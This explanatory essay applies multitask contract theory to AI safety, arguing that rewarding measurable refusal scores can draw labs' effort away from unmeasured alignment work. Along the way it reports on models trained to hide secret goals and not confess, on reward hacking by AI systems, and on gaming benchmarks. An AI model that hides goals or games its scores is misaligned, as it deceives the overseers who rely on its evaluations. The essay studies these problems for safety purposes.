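# How rewarding measurable safety metrics can crowd out unmeasured alignment work

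## Who rewards AI safety work, and what the crowding-out argument says

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, spend part of their staff time and computing power on safety. Outsiders increasingly judge that work by safety scores, which are numbers or grades meant to show how safe a model or lab is. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Economists commonly worry that a worker with several duties who is paid for the one that is easy to measure will tend to neglect the rest. Similarly, rewarding labs for safety scores could draw effort away from safety work that doesn't raise any score.

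Much of the work at risk is alignment work, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Anyone can count how often a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but there is nothing obvious to count when a model has picked up a goal its developers never intended and hides it during tests.

Suppose a lab's safety team has ten people. Five work on getting the model to refuse harmful requests, and the lab publishes its score on a refusal benchmark that customers check before buying. The other five study hidden goals. They train small models to have a secret aim, practise finding it, and plan to use the same methods on the lab's next product. No benchmark measures how well they do. When a competitor overtakes the lab on refusals, the sales staff complain, and the head of safety moves two people from hidden goals to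 refusals for a few months. The refusal score recovers. The hidden-goals project falls behind without customers noticing, although nobody has cheated or stopped caring about safety.

### The parties that reward labs

In economic terms, the customer is a principal, the party that wants work done and sets the reward. The lab is the agent, which does the work and chooses where to direct its effort. A real lab has many principals, and few of them offer it anything like a bonus contract.

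Customers are the most direct case, and the invented refusal benchmark has a close real counterpart. Microsoft sells access to many developers' models through its cloud platform. Liu (2025) announced in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that the platform would rank models by safety as well as by quality, cost and speed. The safety ranking uses HarmBench, a 400-item test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Microsoft says in its *model benchmarks* documentation that the leaderboards "use HarmBench to proxy model safety". Shortly before the launch, PYMNTS, relaying the Financial Times, reported in *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* that the leaderboard was expected to influence which models customers bought.

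*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses an economic model to explain why a business would pay for safety. It assumes that firms building on an AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This result concerns how much a lab invests, whereas the crowding-out worry is about what it invests in, because buyers who can see only a refusal score will pay only for refusals.

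Raters affect a lab's reputation, though they pay nothing. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranks AI companies twice a year. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first in the institute's July ranking. Funders, including investors, foundations and prize sponsors, decide which safety projects get money.

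Governments can delay the release of an AI model. In 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The government was assessing what the model could do, not how well OpenAI had aligned it. Still, early release is valuable to a lab, so a lab that knows which tests could delay it has a strong reason to prepare for them.

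Most of these rewards are less directly tied to measured results than a sales commission, but that may matter less than it seems. Bengt Holmstrom, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, argued in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that employees who want promotion or appreciation misallocate their effort in much the same way as employees who work for bonuses. He was writing about people inside firms, so applying his argument to a company that wants a good grade from a think tank is an analogy, though a fairly natural one, since the company's managers also have careers to advance.

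### The premises

The crowding-out argument starts from four premises. Safety work is "measured" if it raises a rewarded score and "unmeasured" otherwise.

1. Measured and unmeasured safety work compete for the same people, computing power and management attention.
2. The available scores miss properties that matter for safety.
3. Rewards tied to those scores are strong enough to move effort.
4. Nothing else holds the unmeasured work at its old level.

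If all four hold, valuable unmeasured work shrinks. This is the weak conclusion. It leaves open whether the lab has become less safe, because the refusals did improve. The strong conclusion, that total safety falls, needs one more premise:

5. What is lost is worth more than what is gained.

Competition for people (premise 1) is easy to believe for work on hidden goals, which is slow and needs specialists. In the discussion under *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, estimated that building one test model with a hidden objective takes 8 to 12 person-months. He guessed that a second model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3. Anyone who can do this work could presumably also improve refusals. But safety budgets can grow. If customers pay more for safer models, a lab may hire more safety staff, and some tools serve both measured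 and unmeasured work. The premise fails if the reward adds as many people to the safety team as it diverts from unmeasured work.

Premise 2, that scores miss important things, has broad support. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings. Microsoft warns customers that no single open-source benchmark can represent the full safety of a system. Its refusal ranking is based on harmful requests sent without any of the tricks attackers use to get around a refusal.

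Some work on hidden goals can be scored on a benchmark, however. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the most effective tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. But the score grades the auditing tools, on models whose secret the researchers already know. A customer choosing between two commercial models can't use it to find out which has a hidden goal.

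Researchers disagree about whether more such scores would help. Marks argued that alignment researchers struggle to tell whether their work is succeeding, and that the success rate of AI investigators is well suited to become a trusted measure of progress. A critic replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray. Marks agreed, but argued that this metric could become a good one. The dispute matters to the crowding-out argument because a good new metric would make unmeasured work measurable, while a bad one would add another target that competes with that work.

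The strength of a reward (premise 3) is how much the lab gains for each extra point of the score. The reward has no strength if nobody acts on the ranking or if the leading models have all reached the top. Stanford University's AIMS research group already marks the test as saturated on its *HarmBench* page, meaning that it no longer separates strong models well. A lab near the ceiling gains little by assigning two more people to work on refusals. The reports about Microsoft's leaderboard describe how people expected it to affect sales, which is weaker evidence than a record of what customers bought.

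Other forces may protect the unmeasured work (premise 4). Staff may insist on it, or the lab's leaders may fear a disaster. The law could also protect it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can show it was careless, so a lab would owe damages for harm from a hidden goal whether or not any benchmark had covered it. In October 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing interest in the proposal, along with objections that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. While strict liability is only a proposal, it gives a lab much less reason to keep five people working on hidden goals than it would as law.

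Whether the loss outweighs the gain (premise 5) is the hardest question, because the loss is by definition unmeasured. Better refusals have real value, since they may keep instructions for a weapon from someone who would use them. But Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a reason to expect a net loss. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem is plainly unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for illegible problems, which researchers and funders also tend to neglect. On this view, some measured work has negative value even before counting the work it displaced.

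Dai's reasoning depends on leaders holding back when they see a problem, and one reader doubted that they do. The reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The same reader raised the possibility that legible problems are mostly the important ones. If so, rewarding scores would direct effort roughly where it should go, and someone could accept that unmeasured work shrinks and still favor the rewards.

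### Two effects that are easy to confuse with it

The shift in the example is effort substitution, in which people move from unmeasured to measured work because the measured work now brings greater rewards, even if what they care about stays the same. Motivation crowding-out is a psychological effect in which an outside reward weakens a person's own reasons for doing a task. It would occur in the example if the refusal researchers, once praised for the score, lost interest in dangerous requests that the benchmark leaves out. The two effects can occur together. A manager can counter effort substitution by changing the rewards or reserving staff for the neglected project, but neither step is sure to restore lost motivation.

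Effort substitution also differs from Goodhart's law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the law, as it applies to compliance, as people optimising for a metric once it becomes a target and losing sight of the outcome it was meant to capture. Goodhart's law depends on a mismatch between the metric and that outcome, but effort substitution can happen without one. Even if the refusal benchmark measured refusals perfectly, the hidden-goals project would still lose two people.

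### From teachers' pay to AI alignment

The formal version of the argument grew out of an American debate around 1990 over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, noticed that standard economic theory could not represent the opponents' concern because it gave the agent a single task. They showed that when an agent divides limited attention among several tasks, a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding the tasks that compete with it for attention.

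Others had seen the danger earlier. In his lecture, Holmstrom cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". He says economics went further by studying what an employer can do instead, such as dividing the tasks between different people.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the idea to AI. It compared an employment contract to a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions during training. Both leave things out because nobody can foresee every situation and some of what people want is too hard to specify. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

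Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, whose designer faces the same problem as the teacher. The designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing. It is much harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows, and a strong reward for arriving quickly may make the car worse at this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded, by analogy from economic theory, that designers should sometimes weaken or remove the reward for an easily measured outcome. They ran no experiment to test this.

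In their paper, and in two others, the agent is the AI system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems whose behaviour designers can only partly check. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an AI agent that splits a fixed capacity, *A*, between useful services, *a*, and an unauthorised task, *b*, that raises a score it values, so that *A* = *a* + *b*. In the crowding-out argument about safety scores, the agent is the lab. Both problems can occur in the same lab if customers reward it for its refusal score and it rewards its model for refusing.

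Premise 4, the claim that nothing else protects unmeasured work, is harder to defend for a lab than for a model, because a lab consists of people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase, although the contract never mentions one, because law, custom and conscience fill in the missing terms.

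## Why effort moves to the measured task: the multitask model

Like the worker who walks around the vase, the agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has their own reasons for doing the job well. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and need a reward only to go beyond it, so an agent on a fixed wage still does some useful work.

In the simplest version, the agent puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. For the lab with ten safety staff, *t*₁ is work on refusals and *t*₂ is work on hidden goals. The principal sees only a score, which equals *t*₁ plus noise with mean zero and variance *s*². The score does not depend on *t*₂. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum, *b*, plus *a* for each point of the score.

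The agent bears a private cost, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). For a lab, this covers salaries, computing power and the products it could have built instead, less whatever the lab gains from safety work for reasons of its own. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The agent also dislikes risk, to a degree *r*, and a reward tied to a noisy score makes its income uncertain. Altogether, the arrangement is worth this much to the agent:

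*a**t*₁ + *b* − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*r**a*²*s*²

The last term is what the agent would give up to be rid of the uncertainty.

Rewarding every point equally is a simplification, but it keeps the incentive constant. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022), a review of the theory, describes a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a quarterly quota. Once sales pass the quota, or fall too far short to reach it, the salesperson has no reason to keep working. A constant commission gives the same reason to work every day. Rewards for labs are probably less even than a commission, since overtaking a rival on a leaderboard may win customers while widening the lead wins none. The model is therefore a better guide to gradual changes in a reward than to a race for first place.

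### How the agent divides its effort

The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort, this means that

*C*₁ = *a* and *C*₂ = 0

Under the second condition, the agent still does as much of the unmeasured task as it would do willingly, but no more.

The effect of a stronger reward depends on *C*₁₂, the amount by which one more unit of measured work raises the cost of one more unit of unmeasured work. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. The refusals team takes engineers and chips that the hidden-goals team also needs, hidden-goals work becomes more expensive, and the lab does less of it. If *C*₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and a reward for one increases both. If it is zero, the reward leaves the unmeasured work alone. Hong, Hossain and colleagues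 (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, derive the size of the shift from the agent's two conditions:

change in *t*₂ = −(*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂) × change in *t*₁

Here *C*₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of an extra unit of unmeasured work rises as the agent does more of it.

In this model, premise 1 of the crowding-out argument, that the two kinds of safety work compete, means that *C*₁₂ is positive. Premise 4, that nothing else keeps effort on the unmeasured work, means that *C*₂₂ isn't very large. If the lab's leaders grow more alarmed with each person who leaves the hidden-goals team, each further cut hurts the lab more than the last. *C*₂₂ is then large, and the team loses few people.

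An invented lab shows how far effort can move. It chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

(*a* + 1)*t*₁ + *t*₂ − (*t*₁² + *t*₂²)/2 − *g**t*₁*t*₂

The lab values each unit of either kind of safety work at 1 for its own reasons, and customers add *a* for each unit of measured work. The squared terms make effort increasingly expensive. The number *g* is *C*₁₂, the degree to which the tasks get in each other's way. The fixed payment and the risk term don't affect how the lab divides its effort, so they drop out. The lab's two conditions are *t*₁ + *g**t*₂ = *a* + 1 and *t*₂ + *g**t*₁ = 1, and solving them gives

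*t*₁ = (1 + *a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*²) and *t*₂ = (1 − *g*(1 + *a*)) / (1 − *g*²)

The table below shows the results for *g* = 0.5. Its last two columns give the total safety benefit before costs, counting each unit of measured work as worth 1.

| Reward *a* | Measured work *t*₁ | Unmeasured work *t*₂ | Benefit if unmeasured work is worth 3 per unit | Benefit if it is worth 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
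| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At a reward of 1, the lab stops working on hidden goals altogether. It still values each unit of that work as much as before, but the reward from customers for the measured task now outweighs that value.

### When total safety falls

Unmeasured work shrinks in every row of the table, which is the weak conclusion of the crowding-out argument. The strong conclusion, that total safety falls, holds only if unmeasured work is worth enough relative to measured work. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much as a unit of measured work, the benefit falls from 2.67 to 2.33 and then to 2. If the two are worth the same, the same shift of staff raises the benefit from 1.33 to 1.67 and then to 2.

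The break-even point is easy to find. Each extra unit of measured work displaces *g* units of unmeasured work, half a unit in this case. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the safety value of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work. The reward then raises total safety if *B*₁ is greater than *g**B*₂, and lowers it if *B*₁ is smaller. With *g* = 0.5, unmeasured work has to be worth more than twice as much as measured work before the reward does net harm. If the tasks competed only weakly, with *g* = 0.1, it would have to be worth more than ten times as much.

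The strong conclusion therefore holds only if hidden goals are more dangerous than a few missed refusals and each improvement in refusals also takes a good deal of effort away from the team working on hidden goals. Nobody has measured how much effort is lost per improvement inside a lab.

Rewarding measured work can even increase unmeasured work. Suppose that, to raise its refusal score, the lab builds software that generates and grades thousands of test conversations, and the hidden-goals team can use the same software. Measured work then makes unmeasured work easier. With *g* = −0.5, the lab does 2 units of each kind of work when there is no reward. A reward of 0.5 raises measured work to 2.67 and unmeasured work to 2.33, and a reward of 1 raises them to 3.33 and 2.67. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work, the safety benefit rises from 8 to 9.67 to 11.33. If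 the two are worth the same, it rises from 4 to 5 to 6. The benefit with no reward is higher here than at higher values of *g* only because the work is easier, so the effect of the reward is the change in benefit from one reward level to the next.

### How strong the reward should be

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the best reward for a principal who understands all this. The fixed sum *b* moves money between the two parties without changing the agent's effort, so they look for the reward that maximizes the total, which is the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost and the burden of risk.

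A slightly stronger reward brings in more measured work. Each extra unit is worth *B*₁ to the principal and costs the agent *a*, for a net gain of *B*₁ − *a*. If the tasks are substitutes, the stronger reward also loses unmeasured work worth *B*₂ per unit. The agent saves nothing by giving up the first sliver of it, because it was doing that work willingly (*C*₂ = 0). Finally, the stronger reward increases the agent's risk. At the best reward these effects cancel out, which gives

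*a* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r**s*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

where *C*₁₁ is the rate at which the cost of an extra unit of measured work rises.

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. In the invented lab it is *B*₁ − *g**B*₂, the same quantity that decides whether total safety rises. The denominator shrinks the reward when the score is noisy, when the agent dislikes risk, or when the agent responds only weakly to rewards. It is always positive, so noise can weaken a good reward but can't turn it into a harmful one. If the agent has only one task, the formula reduces to *B*₁ / (1 + *r**s*²*C*₁₁), and when the score has no noise, the principal should pay the full value of the work.

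A second task changes that advice even when the score is perfect. In the invented lab with *g* = 0.5, no noise and equally valuable tasks, the best reward is 0.5, half of what it would be if refusals were the lab's only job. The safety benefit in the table keeps rising up to a reward of 1, but beyond 0.5 the added safety is worth less than the extra effort it takes from the lab. With enough noise to make *r**s*² equal to 1, the best reward falls to 0.29. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much, the formula gives −0.5, which means customers would do best to charge the lab for each point of its refusal score until it stopped working on refusals.

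Nobody would run such a scheme, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out a practical obstacle. An agent who can freely lower its score will do so to escape the charge, and a lab could easily make its model refuse less. The best workable reward is then zero, even though the task is valuable and the principal can measure it perfectly. When the tasks are complements, the principal should instead raise the reward. At *g* = −0.5, with no noise and equally valuable tasks, the best reward is 1.5, more than the measured work alone is worth, because it also pays for additional unmeasured work.

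Refusals and hidden-goals work might be worth more together than apart, since good refusals are of little use in a model that is secretly trying to get around them. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the formula has no separate term for such interactions in the principal's benefit, only for interactions in the agent's cost. For a lab, the relevant interaction is whether doing one kind of work makes the other easier.

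The formula is a benchmark, and real safety rewards may differ greatly from it. A lab's reward comes from many principals, few of whom have any reason to think about the hidden-goals team. The agent's two conditions don't depend on who chose the reward or why, so the predicted shift of effort applies even to a reward that nobody designed.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 covers an extreme case, in which the agent's cost depends only on its total effort, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. They wanted to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing a remodel on time, even though delays are frequent and disruptive and such bonuses are common in commercial construction contracts.

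The builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing if the builder gives no attention to the things the homeowner can't measure.

- With a fixed wage, the builder willingly works a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. The homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture and get it.
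- With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care. The builder spends every hour on speed, and the job is worth nothing.
- With a penalty for speed, the builder spends every hour on care but works fewer hours than before. The homeowner could have had more care than that under the fixed wage.

The fixed wage is the better contract. This result doesn't depend on the builder disliking risk, so it holds even for a risk-neutral builder, for whom *r* is zero. Older theories explained weak rewards mainly as a way to spare workers from risk, an explanation that would hardly apply to a large company. On the multitask account, commercial buyers can safely offer the bonus because their projects are more standardised and they can specify and monitor quality.

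The invented lab approaches this case as *g* approaches 1. Unmeasured work stops once the reward reaches 1/*g* − 1. This threshold is 1 when *g* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is 1, any positive reward is enough to stop unmeasured work.

How closely a real lab fits the assumption of perfect substitution depends on the resource. Chips are nearly interchangeable, since a lab can run either kind of experiment on them, but a specialist who has spent years studying how models conceal their aims may be of limited use to the refusals team. Holmstrom and Milgrom list this assumption as a caveat because it rules out tasks that complement each other. The other assumption, that the unmeasured task is essential, will appeal to people who think that one capable model with a well-hidden goal could undo every other precaution. Someone who expects failures to be smaller and more varied has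 less reason to accept it, and without it a modest reward for the measured task can do more good than harm.

A principal with a rough measure of the neglected task can reward that task too. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom explains that when the agent merely divides its time between the two tasks and the neglected one is essential, the principal should reward both equally. Both rewards then have to be weak because one of the measures is poor.

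Some evidence suggests that firms do hold back rewards in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein of electronics companies, which used both independent sales agents and their own sales staff. The harder it was to measure an individual's sales, the more likely a company was to use its own staff. Holmstrom adds that the independent agents were paid only by commission, while the staff had fixed wages. Unlike an AI lab's customers, however, these companies could choose both the contract and the kind of worker, and could watch what their staff did all day.

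### A test in five factories

The studies of sales staff concern the contracts that firms choose. Hong and colleagues tested the more basic prediction that a reward for one task reduces effort on another. They worked with five firms in Fujian, China, whose workers assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected quality only lightly, and couldn't trace a faulty item to the worker who made it. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who had made it.

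For part of the experiment, 126 workers could earn an output bonus worth roughly 40% of their base pay. Output per hour rose by 16.2%, but the defect rate rose by 72.4%, even though the workers knew that quality mattered.

Earlier tests had given mixed results, and many found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues suggest this was because somebody could usually see the neglected task. In one well-known study, workers paid per windshield installed had to redo faulty ones at their own expense. In another, a journal paid academics to review papers on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors got slightly shorter. A lab's customers are more like the factory managers, who couldn't see the neglected task.

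Quality fell mainly among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, raised their output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant rise in defects. In the journal version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again found a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages. They attribute the difference to piece-rate workers already producing about as much as they could. The invented lab can't reproduce this pattern, because its quadratic costs make each equal increase in the reward shift the same amount of effort until none is left on the unmeasured work.

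If labs resemble the piece-rate workers, a new leaderboard might have little visible effect on alignment work, because competition for customers would already have drawn away most of the people who were going to leave it. Researchers who compared staffing before and after the leaderboard launched would see little change and could wrongly conclude that rewards don't matter.

The experiment is also relevant to raters who pay nothing, because attention alone can act as a reward, at least for workers assembling clocks. An encouraging letter with no money attached raised their output by 9%, and the effect lasted for the whole experiment.

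### Adding capability work

So far the invented lab has done only safety work. Real labs spend most of their resources on other work, especially capability work, which makes their models more powerful. If a safety reward draws people from capability work, the hidden-goals team may not lose anyone.

Let *t*₃ be capability work, which the lab values at 1.5 per unit. Suppose that each kind of safety work competes with capability work as strongly as the two safety tasks competed before, at 0.5, but that the safety tasks no longer compete directly with each other. The lab now maximises

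(*a* + 1)*t*₁ + *t*₂ + 1.5*t*₃ − (*t*₁² + *t*₂² + *t*₃²)/2 − 0.5*t*₁*t*₃ − 0.5*t*₂*t*₃

A reward of 0.5 for measured safety has very different effects depending on which budgets the lab can change.

| Situation | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reward of 0.5, all budgets flexible | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reward of 0.5, lab's total effort fixed at 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
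| Reward of 0.5, safety effort fixed at 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With flexible budgets, the hidden-goals team's unmeasured safety work rises by half, because the reward shifts effort out of capability work and frees computing power and management time that the team can use. If the lab can't grow, the extra measured work comes entirely from capability work, and the hidden-goals team's effort doesn't change. If the lab instead holds its safety budget constant, capability work stays the same and the hidden-goals team loses half its effort.

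Flexible budgets don't guarantee that unmeasured work rises. In this example, it rises only if the competition between the two safety tasks is below 0.25, the product of each task's competition with capability work (0.5 × 0.5). If the two safety tasks compete at 0.5, unmeasured work falls by 0.5 for each unit of reward, compared with 0.67 when there is no capability work to draw on.

A fixed safety budget harms unmeasured work more than competition between the tasks does. When the total can't change, every unit added to measured work has to come out of unmeasured work, even when the tasks are complements. If the lab that builds testing software both teams can use (*g* = −0.5) holds its total safety effort at 4 units, a reward of 0.5 lowers unmeasured effort from 2 to 1.83. With a flexible budget, the same reward raised it to 2.33.

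Labs have plenty of resources outside safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) included figures on how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Moving one percentage point of that computing power into safety would expand safety's share by about a sixth. The figure covers one lab for one week, and we can't tell from it whether a better refusal score would persuade managers to make such a move. Computing power may also be easier to move than people who know how to look for hidden goals.

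A lab can also expand safety research by using computing power that would have served customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If safety's extra share comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves customers with worse services than they would otherwise have had later on. Two labs with the same increase in safety work may therefore face different risks, depending on which activity they cut. Gan treats safety research as a single activity, so the model can't show what happens to the unmeasured part of it.

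The effect probably also depends on how long the lab has to respond. A head of safety who must respond to a bad score this quarter can usually move only the people already on the team, which is the fixed-budget case. Over a year or two, the lab can hire or shift computing power from other projects. Unmeasured work might therefore fall soon after a reward appears and recover later, if the lab's leaders decide that safety as a whole has become more profitable. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research. A minimum leaves room for growth, but a lab that treated it as a target would have fixed its safety budget, so every unit added to measured safety work would be taken from unmeasured safety work.

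### The AI model as the agent

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply the same logic to an AI model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed budget of computation among several aspects of quality, and its evaluators score only some of them. The agent partly shares the designer's true priorities and partly follows the score. Wang and Huang prove that the unscored aspects never get more effort than they should, and that they get less whenever every aspect gets some. They conclude that reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its designer wanted, is a predictable result of incomplete evaluation under any training method. Much of this result depends on the fixed budget, as it did for the lab with a fixed safety budget, because any effort a scored aspect gains must come from another aspect. They also assume that effort on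 one aspect improves only that aspect. They concede that careful reasoning might improve accuracy and coherence together, but argue, without a proof, that some neglect would remain. Their most consequential assumption is that an agent that nobody scored would divide its effort perfectly, because removing the score from their equations leaves priorities exactly proportional to the designer's own. Scoring the agent therefore can't improve on leaving it unscored, and can't increase total effort as rewards can in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

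## What safety scores miss

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the score on the measured task equals the agent's effort plus noise, so only the noise can make it inaccurate. Real safety scores have worse faults, several of which fall under premise 2 of the crowding-out argument, that the available scores miss properties that matter for safety. Fixing one of these faults may not fix another.

### Noise, distortion and gaming

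Noise is random variation unrelated to the agent's effort. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a benchmark tests it on 400 of them picked at random. Chance alone will typically put the measured rate about one percentage point away from the true one. Two equally safe models can easily score two points apart, and a customer who buys the higher-scoring one gains no safety. A larger benchmark reduces the noise, but halving the typical error takes four times as many questions.

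Distortion is the gap between what raises a score and what raises the value the score stands for. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe a clear case. It concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better. For a model that is right with probability *p* and always states a confidence of *c*, the score has two parts:

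Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and only the first measures calibration. The second mostly reflects how many questions the model gets right. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time but reports 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model ranks first, and testing on more questions wouldn't change that. The Brier score can work well for comparing two calibration methods on a single model, but it is misleading for ranking different models. Ren and colleagues recommend using the square root of the first part alone, which gives 0 for the weak model and 0.1 for the strong one.

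Gaming a metric means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a lab could train its model on a benchmark's published requests until it refused all of them, yet leave it just as willing to answer other harmful requests.

People often call both of these last two faults "gaming". *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2007) separates them by cause and calls the second one manipulation. Distortion arises when whoever designs the reward gives parts of the job too much or too little weight. Manipulation comes later, when the agent exploits something it knows and the principal doesn't, so even a well-balanced score is open to it. In the refusal example, the lab knows which requests it used in training and its customers don't.

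Reducing noise can also make distortion worse. A company that judges a manager by one department's profits instead of the whole firm's removes much of the luck from the result, but it also stops rewarding the manager for helping other departments. Similarly, anyone can repeat a test based on a fixed list of harmful requests and compare the results, because the list leaves out most of what a safe model has to do.

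Gibbs and colleagues surveyed owners and managers at 326 car dealerships to see how firms deal with imperfect performance measures. The dealerships gave the most weight to measures that were less noisy, less distorted and harder to manipulate. None put customer satisfaction into a bonus formula, and owners who wanted to reward it used their own judgement. The survey relied on people's perceptions and covered one industry, but it suggests that employers recognise when a measure is too poor to base bonuses on. A company choosing an AI model can also use judgement, but it sees far less of the lab's work than a dealership owner sees of a sales manager's.

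### Why a precise score can be a bad one

In papers of 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker explained why removing noise isn't enough. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, build on his model. In its simplest form, an agent puts effort *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on into several tasks. Each unit of effort on the first task adds *f*₁ to the value and *g*₁ to the score, and the other tasks work in the same way:

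value = *f*₁*t*₁ + *f*₂*t*₂ + …

score = *g*₁*t*₁ + *g*₂*t*₂ + … + noise

Effort costs the agent ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂² + …), so working more on one task doesn't make work on another more costly, and the agent does nothing without a reward. If the principal pays *a* for each point of the score, the agent chooses *t*₁ = *a**g*₁, *t*₂ = *a**g*₂ and so on. What the principal values doesn't affect how the agent divides its effort.

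It helps to picture the *f*s and the *g*s as two arrows, with lengths *F* and *G* and an angle *θ* between them. If the arrows point the same way, whatever raises the score raises the value in the same proportion. With *r* for the agent's dislike of risk and *s*² for the variance of the noise, the best reward is

*a* = *F**G* cos *θ* / (*G*² + *r**s*²)

When the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward becomes (*F*/*G*) cos *θ*, as Gibbons and Kaplan give it in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*. The ratio *F*/*G* only converts points of the score into units of value. The cosine is 1 when the arrows line up and 0 when they are at right angles, and Baker used the angle as his measure of distortion. Even with the best reward, a score with no noise achieves only cos² *θ* of the net gain that a perfectly aligned score would bring.

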